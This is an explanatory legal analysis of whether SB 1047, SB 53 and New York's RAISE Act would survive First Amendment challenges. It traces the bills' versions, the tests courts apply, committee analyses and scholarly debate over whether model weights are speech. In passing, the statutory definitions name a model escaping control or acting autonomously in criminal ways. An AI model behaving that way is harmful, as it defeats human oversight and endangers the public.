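# Would SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act survive the First Amendment? What legal scholars argued and what happened

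## The three laws and the constitutional tests applied to them

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills on catastrophic risk from the most powerful AI models. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three bills concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act also included auxiliary threshold, a computing cost of more than $100 million.

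The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from "abridging the freedom of speech". It binds the states as well as Congress, and it protects companies as well as individuals. A statute about bioweapons and cyberattacks can raise free speech questions in two ways. First, a limit on releasing a model might restrict speech. A developer who posts a model for anyone to download is publishing a file of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model outputs, and those outputs are largely text and images. Second, a duty to publish a safety document makes a company speak when it might prefer not to, which lawyers call compelled speech.

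The early debate was mostly about restrictions on speech. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, law professors Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) answered critics of SB 1047 who held that model weights and outputs are protected speech. By 2026, the focus had shifted to compelled speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warned that state disclosure mandates may violate the First Amendment and called California an early test case. The AI company xAI has sued over another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

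### SB 1047, as the Senate passed it and as Newsom vetoed it

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024. Some of the best-known legal commentary is about a version that the legislature later rewrote.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1. At that stage a developer could take one of two routes. One was to claim a "limited duty exemption". Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the definition: the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one, with a margin for safety and for changes that others might make to the model after training. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), in the print of 16 April, two amendments before the Senate vote, shows how the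 claim would have worked. A hazardous capability meant the power to enable any of several harms:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

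The developer certified the exemption, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. A developer who made an honest mistake before training stayed in compliance if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and switched the model off until it met the other duties.

A developer who could not claim the exemption had to take precautions, including protecting the weights from theft, building the ability to shut the model down, writing and following a safety protocol, testing the trained model and adding safeguards before release. The April print also barred such a developer from starting training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, a limit that the vetoed bill does not contain. The April print was already softer than the March version. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier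 Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the March version required every covered developer to determine before training whether it could certify the model as safe, and let the Attorney General ask a court to order deletion of a dangerous model and its weights.

Salib and colleagues published their defence of the two-route bill on 7 June 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed amendments that eliminated the exemption, so that every covered developer would owe the same duties. The committee's staff also said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". Their draft was closer to one than the final bill, however, because from 2028 it would have required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited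 auditor before release.

The California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required a developer, before training a model, to put reasonable security in place, build the shutdown capability and write a safety framework (the bill called it a "safety and security protocol") explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the framework and let the Attorney General see the full one. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.

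SB 1047 barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This prohibition was at the centre of the free speech dispute. Developers did not need state approval before release. They assessed the risk themselves, had to file a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release, and could be held liable for that assessment later. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model that merely repeated a public textbook would not have triggered the ban.

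Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model just over the $100 million floor, those caps come to about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also issue injunctions and award damages, including punitive damages. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had duties, chiefly to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

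### SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) traces SB 53 to that group's work. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dropped SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its mandatory shutdown capability and its audits, and mostly requires developers to disclose information.

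Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates, have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as potentially catastrophic, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks from using models inside the company. The statute lets the company choose the thresholds and mitigations. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

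Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report contains mostly routine details, including a website address, a means of contact, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

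Other information goes to the state in reports that the act exempts from California's public records law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

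SB 53 also bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities or to responsible people in the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The Attorney General enforces the act's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. An earlier draft capped them at $10 million, according to the California Legislature's bill analysis.

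### The RAISE Act before and after its amendment

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Commentary from 2025 is therefore about the act before it was amended.

The June 2025 text of the RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares it with the later version provision by provision. Under the June text, a large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol and hire an independent auditor each year, and could not retaliate against employees who raised safety concerns.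 Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The amendment to the RAISE Act removed the limit on deploying dangerous models, the audits and the whistleblower section, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In their place, lawmakers copied SB 53's requirements for a framework and a transparency report, along with its definition of catastrophic risk. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours against California's 15 days, but both states require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger.

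New York also added a condition that California lacks. Cooley explains that a large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs before it builds, releases or runs a frontier model in the state. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from another law firm, the statement covers the company's names, its offices and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5 percent or more. A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The filing has nothing to do with the model's safety, but it is still formally a condition the developer must meet before deploying.

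The table groups the duties by type because a court is likely to treat an order to install security quite differently from an order to publish a document.

| Type of duty | SB 1047 (vetoed text) | RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (amended March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on release | No release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No deployment at unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; transparency report due by the time of deployment | No ban based on risk; ownership statement and fee required; transparency report due by the time of deployment |
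| Orders to act | Security, shutdown capability, safeguards, yearly audit, following the safety framework, whistleblower protection | Safety protocol, yearly audit, whistleblower protection | Following the company's own safety framework, whistleblower protection | Following the company's own safety framework |
| Public disclosures | Redacted safety framework and audit report | Safety protocol and redacted audit report | Safety framework, transparency reports | Safety framework, transparency reports |
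| Reports to the state, largely confidential | Incidents within 72 hours, compliance statements, full documents on request | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 15 days (24 hours if danger is imminent), summaries of internal-use risk | Incidents within 72 hours (24 hours if danger is imminent), summaries of internal-use risk, ownership statement |

SB 53 also contains a rule that fits none of these rows. It forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and forbids a large developer to mislead the public about its compliance with its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The rule directly restricts speech, but only speech that is materially false or misleading.

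### The tests a court could apply

A judge who hears a free speech challenge first asks whether the law burdens speech. If it does not, the state needs only a rational reason for the law and almost always wins. A speed limit, for example, does not count as a burden on speech just because it delays newspaper deliveries. If the law does burden speech, the judge chooses a test based on the kind of speech and burden involved.

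**Strict scrutiny** is the hardest test for a law to pass. It normally applies when a law singles out speech for its subject or message. The state must prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, which usually means that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest. Gilbert, Arizona, allowed election signs to be larger and stay up longer than a church's signs directing people to its services. Because the rules depended on a sign's content, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny in 2015 and struck them down.

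**The O'Brien test** is a form of intermediate scrutiny for laws that target conduct but incidentally restrict some expression. In 1968, the Supreme Court upheld David O'Brien's conviction for burning his draft card in protest against the Vietnam War, because the government needed the cards to run the draft. Under the test, a law must be within the government's powers and further an important or substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. The incidental burden on speech must be no greater than is essential to further that interest, but the state does not have to choose the least restrictive means available. Salib and colleagues give the example of a state that bans outdoor fires in a dry year, which also stops protesters from burning effigies. The ban survives because its purpose is to prevent wildfires.

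**The Central Hudson test**, from a 1980 case about an electric company's advertising, is the intermediate test for restrictions on commercial speech, meaning speech tied to a commercial transaction. The state may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. To restrict other commercial speech, the state must show that its interest is substantial, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that the restriction reaches no further than necessary. Later cases read the last requirement as a reasonable fit. In 1996, the Supreme Court struck down a Rhode Island law that banned shops from advertising liquor prices in order to reduce drinking, because the state had little evidence that the ban worked and could have raised taxes instead.

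**The Zauderer test** applies to compelled commercial speech. Courts generally treat orders to speak with as much suspicion as orders to be silent, so a state cannot make a driver display a licence plate motto that offends the driver's beliefs. But states have more room to require businesses to disclose facts about what they sell. In 1985 the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" terms to add that losing clients might still owe court costs. The required statement must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a legitimate state interest, and neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. A requirement that fails these conditions faces a stricter test. Calorie counts on restaurant menus are a familiar example of a required disclosure. The Ohio rule aimed to prevent deception, but several federal appeals courts have accepted other aims, such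 as public health.

A **prior restraint** is a rule that stops speech before it happens, typically by requiring official permission, instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such rules unconstitutional. Maryland once required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors before showing them. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that such a scheme is constitutional only if the censor acts within a short fixed period, goes to court to block a film, and bears the burden of proof there, and if the court rules promptly. A permit requirement for large events in a public park is easier to defend because the parks office considers crowd size and scheduling rather than what the speakers will say, but it still needs clear standards to limit the office's discretion.

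The court's choice of test matters a great deal because each one changes what the state has to prove and how good its evidence must be. Under Zauderer, the city in the calorie-count example needs a sensible link between the numbers and public health, and it has one. If a court applied strict scrutiny to the same rule, the city would have to explain why it could not publish the numbers itself or pay for an advertising campaign, and it would probably lose.

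The choice of test can greatly affect a law's chances, as a recent Texas case shows. Texas required pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. A trial court applied strict scrutiny and suspended the rule. An appeals court required only a rational basis and revived it. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it, over a dissent that would have applied strict scrutiny. The test does not always determine the outcome, since states have occasionally survived strict scrutiny and Rhode Island lost under Central Hudson. But it matters enough that lawyers on both sides of the frontier AI debate spend much effort on how to classify a duty before they argue about whether it is justified.

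### Challenging a whole law or one use of it

A plaintiff can challenge a law, or one of its provisions, as a whole (a facial challenge), or argue only that the state may not enforce it against them in their particular circumstances (an as-applied challenge). A successful facial challenge has a broader effect but is harder to win. In free speech cases, the plaintiff must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones.

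The Supreme Court enforced that requirement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenge by technology trade groups to Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation. The lower courts had focused on a few obvious targets, such as Facebook's news feed, and had not asked how the laws would apply to email, payment services or online marketplaces, so the justices sent both cases back for that analysis.

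SB 53 would raise a similar problem. A company that challenged the transparency report requirement on its face would have to address both the summaries of catastrophic risk, where a free speech objection has some force, and the release date and list of supported languages, where it has very little. An as-applied suit could challenge only a particular statement that the company does not want to make.

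Companies often sue before a law has been enforced against them and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends the law during the case. They must show, among other things, that they will probably win and that waiting would do them irreparable harm. With no record of enforcement to examine, the judge has to rely on the law's text. The RAISE Act's requirements may expand beyond its text. Cooley notes that the new office that will administer the act, part of New York's Department of Financial Services, can write rules and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements".

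## What lawmakers were told about free speech

Before a California committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis for members, covering what the bill would do, who supports and opposes it, and what may need fixing. Four of these analyses, two on SB 1047 and two on SB 53, detail the arguments for and against the bills. None mentions the First Amendment, and neither do the passages staff quoted from opponents' letters. In those passages, opponents wrote about cost, vague wording, open-source models and overlap with federal policy.

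Staff quoted only extracts from letters, so they may have left out a free speech argument. Other committees also reviewed the bills. Still, a member who relied on these four papers would have had no reason to think free speech was an issue.

### SB 1047 in committee

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) is a 38-page analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024. Most of the objections it records came from the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition argued that nobody could certify a model as safe before training it, because the tests need a trained model. Staff replied that the bill only required developers to determine whether they could certify the model, and that it allowed those who could not to train it if they took precautions. The coalition also warned of inconsistent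 state rules that would conflict with the standards federal agencies were preparing. This was a policy argument, and the coalition did not identify a federal law that would override the bill.

Staff were more sympathetic to complaints about vagueness. They accepted that the duty to follow all relevant guidance and "industry best practices" was arguably too vague, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it. Staff did not connect this problem to free speech in their analysis, but vagueness can also make a law unconstitutional. Courts insist on more precision when a law restricts speech, because people who cannot tell what it prohibits may stay silent to be safe.

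The bill reached the Assembly in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) mostly explains the committee's own amendments, two of which relate to speech.

An earlier version of the bill said developers must "refrain from" releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After checking Merriam-Webster, staff concluded that this might only require developers to try not to release such a model, so they replaced it with a flat prohibition. The same set of amendments also required an auditor's certificate before release. These changes made the bill easier to attack on free speech grounds, but staff presented the new prohibition as a clarification and did not consider whether it might restrict speech.

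The other amendment narrowed an exclusion for harm that would have been about as easy to cause without the model. Staff objected that the exclusion might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could have picked up a knife. They limited it to harm from information that was already publicly accessible. Even the narrower version troubled them, because it might give AI companies some of the protection that websites have under Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for what their users post. This is the closest that either SB 1047 analysis comes to discussing a model's output as speech.

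Open source received far more attention than free speech. Developers who publish their weights feared they would have to build a shutdown switch into models that other people had downloaded. The committee rewrote the definition of a shutdown so that the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group with a long record of free speech litigation, registered as "support if amended". Staff listed the group without quoting its letter or describing the changes it wanted.

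### The Chamber of Progress and Will Rinehart

The public campaign against the bill included the free speech objection. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, an undated web page, lists it last of four objections, after unfairness to startups, vague requirements and the threat of perjury charges. In only a few lines, the page calls the bill a prior restraint, predicts a lawsuit and cites two Supreme Court cases as establishing that programming language is protected speech. Neither case was about program code as such. *Reno v. ACLU* concerned indecent material on the internet, and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* concerned the sale of violent video games to minors.

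For support, the Chamber of Progress quotes Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Rinehart had called SB 1047 "probably illegal" in *The Dispatch*, an online magazine, but the quoted passage is about economics. He argues there that lawmakers should tailor their solutions to clearly defined problems, because broad mandates can distort the industry. The word "tailored" recalls the tests that courts use in free speech cases, but the passage does not identify any speech that the bill would restrict, cite a precedent or say which test should apply. Nor does it support the much broader idea that all AI regulation has a First Amendment problem, since an objection to broad mandates would not apply to a narrow one.

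Other opponents quoted on the page came close to the subject of free speech but did not raise it. Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, imagined a hacker who asks a chatbot to write a professional-sounding email from a water plant's IT director. The hacker writes all the malicious code, and the chatbot contributes only ordinary prose. A free speech lawyer could use that example to show how hard it is to tell harmful text from harmless text. Ball used it to argue that the bill might expose developers to a criminal investigation for perjury, which he compared to prosecuting Ford because a robber drove a Mustang.

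A coalition that included the American Consumer Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics warned of a "chilling effect" on research and development rather than speech. In First Amendment law, the phrase describes people who give up lawful speech because they fear punishment.

### SB 53 in committee

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the Senate approved it 37 to 0. Amendments on 8 July 2025 later added the disclosure duties. John Bennett, who was on the staff of the Assembly privacy committee, examined them for a hearing on 16 July in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025).

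Bennett treats disclosure as a lighter alternative to regulation. SB 1047 would have required developers to build a shutdown capability, whereas the committee's amendments to SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they had one. Disclosure costs a company less, but it is not obviously easier for the state to defend under the First Amendment, because it compels speech rather than conduct.

The committee also proposed amendments that would require companies to explain more of their decisions. The 8 July text required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model only if the release would pose a catastrophic risk. The amendments would extend this to every release covered by the company's safety framework, and would also require developers to explain why their test results supported their conclusions. A company that objected to compelled speech could object more strongly to these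 duties than to publishing a release date, because these duties require it to express its own judgement. Bennett justified the transparency reports by citing a comparison Newsom's working group had made to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

The Chamber of Progress objected to "forced transparency" because competitors could learn business strategies from the reports and attackers could learn a model's weaknesses. Those are not compelled speech arguments, although the phrase sounds like one. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition made a similar point about security, comparing the disclosures to a bank posting the positions of its cameras online. The coalition also asked lawmakers to penalize false statements only if the company made them intentionally, or at least recklessly.

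By September lawmakers had narrowed the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025) lists the changes, which staff attributed to opponents' concerns. Several of them reduced what companies would have to say in public:

- Developers no longer had to publish their reasons for releasing a model. Large developers had to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.
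- Assessments of the risks from internal use went to the state in confidential summaries, instead of onto the company's website.
- The ban on false or misleading statements gained its good-faith exception.

SB 53 therefore became easier to defend against a free speech challenge, although the objections on record were about trade secrets, security and paperwork.

Anthropic, one of the companies the bill regulates, wrote in support of it. The company praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and said that it and other leading developers already published safety frameworks and detailed reports on their models. It wanted a legal duty to publish so that competition would not tempt companies to disclose less. Anthropic's support does not settle the legal question, because a company may willingly publish something that the state has no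 power to make its competitors publish.

### Who took part

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was one of the two trade groups that brought the *Moody* case, so it knew the First Amendment arguments well. In September 2025, it wrote to lawmakers about SB 53 with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology trade group. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the letter at length. The quoted text covers the bill's focus on large companies, responsibility for models that others modify, trade secrets, whistleblower rules and penalties, but contains no free speech objection.

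NetChoice, the other trade group in *Moody*, does not appear in any of the four analyses' lists of supporters and opponents. Neither do the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech organization, or the think tanks TechFreedom and the Abundance Institute. All four groups might have been expected to raise a free speech objection. The lists cover only positions registered with the committees, so the groups may have written to the governor or spoken elsewhere.

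The last major amendments to SB 53 were dated 5 September, six days before the hearing, and staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

The two SB 53 analyses also compare the bill with the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. Both comparisons cover penalties, whistleblowers and deadlines for reporting incidents. In July Bennett called New York's requirement for outside audits arguably the most significant difference. Neither comparison mentions New York's ban on deploying dangerous models, which was the most important difference for a free speech challenge.

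### Arguments that could return in court

Some policy objections would need little change to become legal arguments. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition said in 2024 that SB 1047's computing threshold was both too broad and too narrow, because it covered harmless large models and missed dangerous small ones. It made the same complaint about SB 53, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. Challengers in free speech cases often argue that a law covers too much or too little to serve its stated purpose. The coalition could also point out that Newsom's working group had advised against thresholds based on company size.

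Committee staff made concessions that a challenger could quote. In 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that models above the threshold might turn out to be "completely harmless", and partly for that reason it wanted a regulator to be able to adjust the threshold. In its 2025 analyses, the committee described loss of control over AI and widespread harm by malicious users as less established risks that scientists still debated.

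The state would also have evidence to cite. Bennett described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. In a 2022 experiment, researchers altered a drug-discovery system to favour toxicity, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. That system was a specialized tool rather than a frontier model, so the experiment is weaker support for a law about general-purpose models. According to the analyses, companies' voluntary reports also varied widely in detail, which is a more direct argument for requiring disclosure.

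SB 53's drafters addressed some legal risks. Under the July text, the rest of the act would stand if a court struck down one part, and the act would not apply where federal law overrode it. The text also included findings to justify keeping incident reports secret, because California's constitution gives the public a right of access to government records. It included no equivalent finding about the companies' speech.

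### Which text each commentator had

Some commentary on SB 1047 concerns outdated text. On its web page, the Chamber of Progress criticizes the "hazardous capability" certification, which the Assembly committee removed in June 2024. It also claims that every developer would have to certify its model as safe, but the Senate analysis explains that this was wrong even before the removal. The page quotes an article by Rinehart, which presumably addressed the same version of the bill or an earlier one.

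| Commentator | Text under discussion | Treatment of free speech |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate Judiciary Committee, April 2024 | SB 1047, version of 20 March 2024 | None |
| Chamber of Progress, undated, quoting Rinehart | SB 1047, before the June 2024 committee amendments | Last of four objections |
| Salib and colleagues, 7 June 2024 | SB 1047, with the limited duty exemption | Main subject |
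| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, June 2024 | SB 1047, version of 5 June 2024 with proposed amendments | None |
| Bennett, July 2025 | SB 53, version of 8 July 2025 with proposed amendments | None |
| California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, September 2025 | SB 53, version of 5 September 2025 | None |
| Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026 | State AI disclosure laws | Main subject |

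Both the Chamber of Progress and Salib and colleagues were writing about earlier versions of SB 1047 than the one Newsom vetoed. Their arguments about limits on release still apply to the vetoed bill, which kept such a limit, but their arguments about certifying a model before training do not.

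## Whether model weights and model outputs are protected speech

Whether weights and outputs are speech matters most for the limits on release in SB 1047 and the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act. If neither is speech, a state can restrict a model's release about as freely as it restricts the sale of a dangerous chemical. The question matters less for safety frameworks, which are a company's own statements however a court classifies the model.

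Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers prompt the model over the internet, so the public receives only outputs. SB 1047 covered both kinds of release, and a developer could have objected that the weights or the outputs were protected speech.

### Rozenshtein and the code cases

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, joined Mozilla and others in writing to a federal agency that was studying models with public weights. They warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment, citing rulings that treat computer code as speech. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that those rulings do not extend to weights. Two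 months later he co-wrote the defence of SB 1047.

The best known of the rulings is *Bernstein*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get a licence to share it, and the State Department refused one for both the source code and the paper describing it. A trial court held that both were speech and suggested that object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code, was too. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and they expressly declined to rule on object code. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the two sides settled,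 so the opinion has no legal force.

Other appeals courts adopted similar reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another dispute over encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit applied the First Amendment to a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. The Second Circuit covers New York, so federal trial courts there would have to follow *Corley* in a challenge to the RAISE Act, while courts in California do not have to follow *Bernstein*.

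Rozenshtein draws from these cases the modest rule that code can be speech if people use it mainly to communicate with each other. In Rozenshtein's view, weights fail that test because their main use is to make a computer turn a prompt into an output, and because nobody can read them. Rozenshtein prints the Python code for a toy model beside its weights. A beginner can follow the code, but even an expert can learn nothing from the weights without running the model or analysing it by computer.

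One could answer that weights still convey information about themselves, since researchers learn a great deal by studying them. Rozenshtein replies with an argument from the legal scholar Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*. If a thing were speech because people can learn from it, everything would be speech, including a padlock handed to someone as the best way to explain it, or a bank robbery as the most instructive lesson in robbing banks.

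Rozenshtein accepts that the First Amendment could apply in some cases. If an activist posted weights to protest against AI regulation, that would convey a message, although the state could still restrict the posting for an important reason unrelated to the message. Users may also have rights of their own. In his view, a video game's object code is not speech, but a state could not ban the game because people have a right to play it. He argues that AI weights are different because most people use the models through a company's servers and don't need the weights. This argument supports an export control on weights well, but it is a weaker defence of SB 1047, whose limit on release would also have applied to access through those servers.

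### Paradis's reply

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reached the opposite conclusion that July. Paradis, a lawyer at the firm Steptoe who also teaches at Columbia, begins by separating algorithms from models. An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. A model is the data on which the algorithm works. Courts have long given instructions, such as guides to tax evasion or drug manufacture, only moderate protection. Paradis thinks that the weights of a language model deserve more, and the argument runs as follows:

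1. The training data of a language model consists of speech.
2. People choose that data and decide how much weight to give each part, so that the model represents the world in the way they want.
3. The First Amendment protects people who select and arrange the speech of others, as a newspaper editor does.
4. A language model is therefore a compilation of speech, and deserves as much protection as its parts.

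The third step rests on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided earlier that month. The Court sent the cases back to the lower courts, but a majority of the justices also explained that a social media company engages in expression when it curates other people's posts, even if it uses algorithms.

Paradis also rejects the objection that nobody can read weights, because almost all electronic speech needs a machine to decode it, including the pits on a compact disc and the pulses in a fibre-optic cable. Speech also doesn't need a definite meaning, since the First Amendment protects instrumental music. Paradis adds that weights do carry a point of view, because a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC.

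Part of this disagreement is about whether weights are instructions or data, and a court could call them either without making a technical mistake. A language model runs on a fairly short program that converts the prompt into numbers, combines them with the weights through many multiplications and additions, picks a likely next piece of text, and repeats the process. The weights are data because the program reads them and does arithmetic with them. They are also the reason one model writes working code and another writes nonsense, so it is fair to compare them to instructions.

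The comparison with a compilation is more doubtful. Readers of an anthology see the poems the editor chose, and Facebook users see the posts, but a weights file doesn't show anyone its training texts, apart from passages the model happens to have memorized. Paradis concedes that a language model abstracts from its sources far more than ordinary compression does, but argues that no existing precedent makes this matter. That is true, but no existing precedent treats such a file as a compilation either.

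### Four files under the two theories

The two theories are easier to compare when applied to specific files. Neither Rozenshtein nor Paradis discusses all four files below, so some entries extend what they say about similar cases.

| File | Can a person read it? | What a computer gets from it | Rozenshtein's theory | Paradis's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, with training | A working program | Speech, if people use it to exchange ideas | Usually instructions, with moderate protection |
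| Compressed song | No | The recording | Not speech as a file, but a ban would violate listeners' rights | Speech |
| Weights of a language model | No | New text that varies with the prompt | Not speech | Speech |
| Weights of a protein model | No | A predicted structure | Not speech | Whatever protection scientific data has |

Paradis is right that unreadability does not settle whether a file is speech. A state that banned a song file would be banning the music, and no court would uphold the ban on the ground that people cannot hear the data without a player. But decoding a song file gives back a recording that a musician made and chose to publish, while running a language model produces text that nobody had written before. If weights are not speech, the better reason is that they contain no particular message, rather than that they are hard to read.

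A problem with Paradis's theory is that it would usually give a training program's source code less protection than the model's weights. Engineers write that code in Python, discuss it and teach it in graduate courses, whereas the weights are billions of numbers that no engineer wrote or can explain.

Under Paradis's theory, whether weights are speech depends heavily on the training data. Paradis limits the argument to language models and assumes that a model of proteins, or of the game of Go, gets only the protection that scientific data gets. Two weights files could look alike and run on similar software, and one would be speech because its developer trained it on books. A developer may train a frontier model on both books and laboratory data, and Paradis does not say how a court should classify such a model. Rozenshtein treats the two kinds of weights alike. Rozenshtein responds to the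 suggestion that weights are a form of scientific data by saying that people use them mainly to run models and seldom to describe the world.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, take a middle position that nearly reverses Paradis's. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, which people write and discuss, but not the weights. They compare a language model to a skyscraper, whose design has expressive parts, such as the architecture, and functional parts, such as the lift shafts and fire exits. They admit the comparison is imperfect, because a language model's function is to produce expression and its expressive and functional parts are harder to separate.

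Mark and Scher also rely on *Bernstein* for more than it decided. They write that the Ninth Circuit found object code unprotected and that weights resemble object code, but the court did not rule on object code. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies ways to halt dangerous AI development. On the project's web page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) presents the work as a starting point by a mentored fellow on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise.

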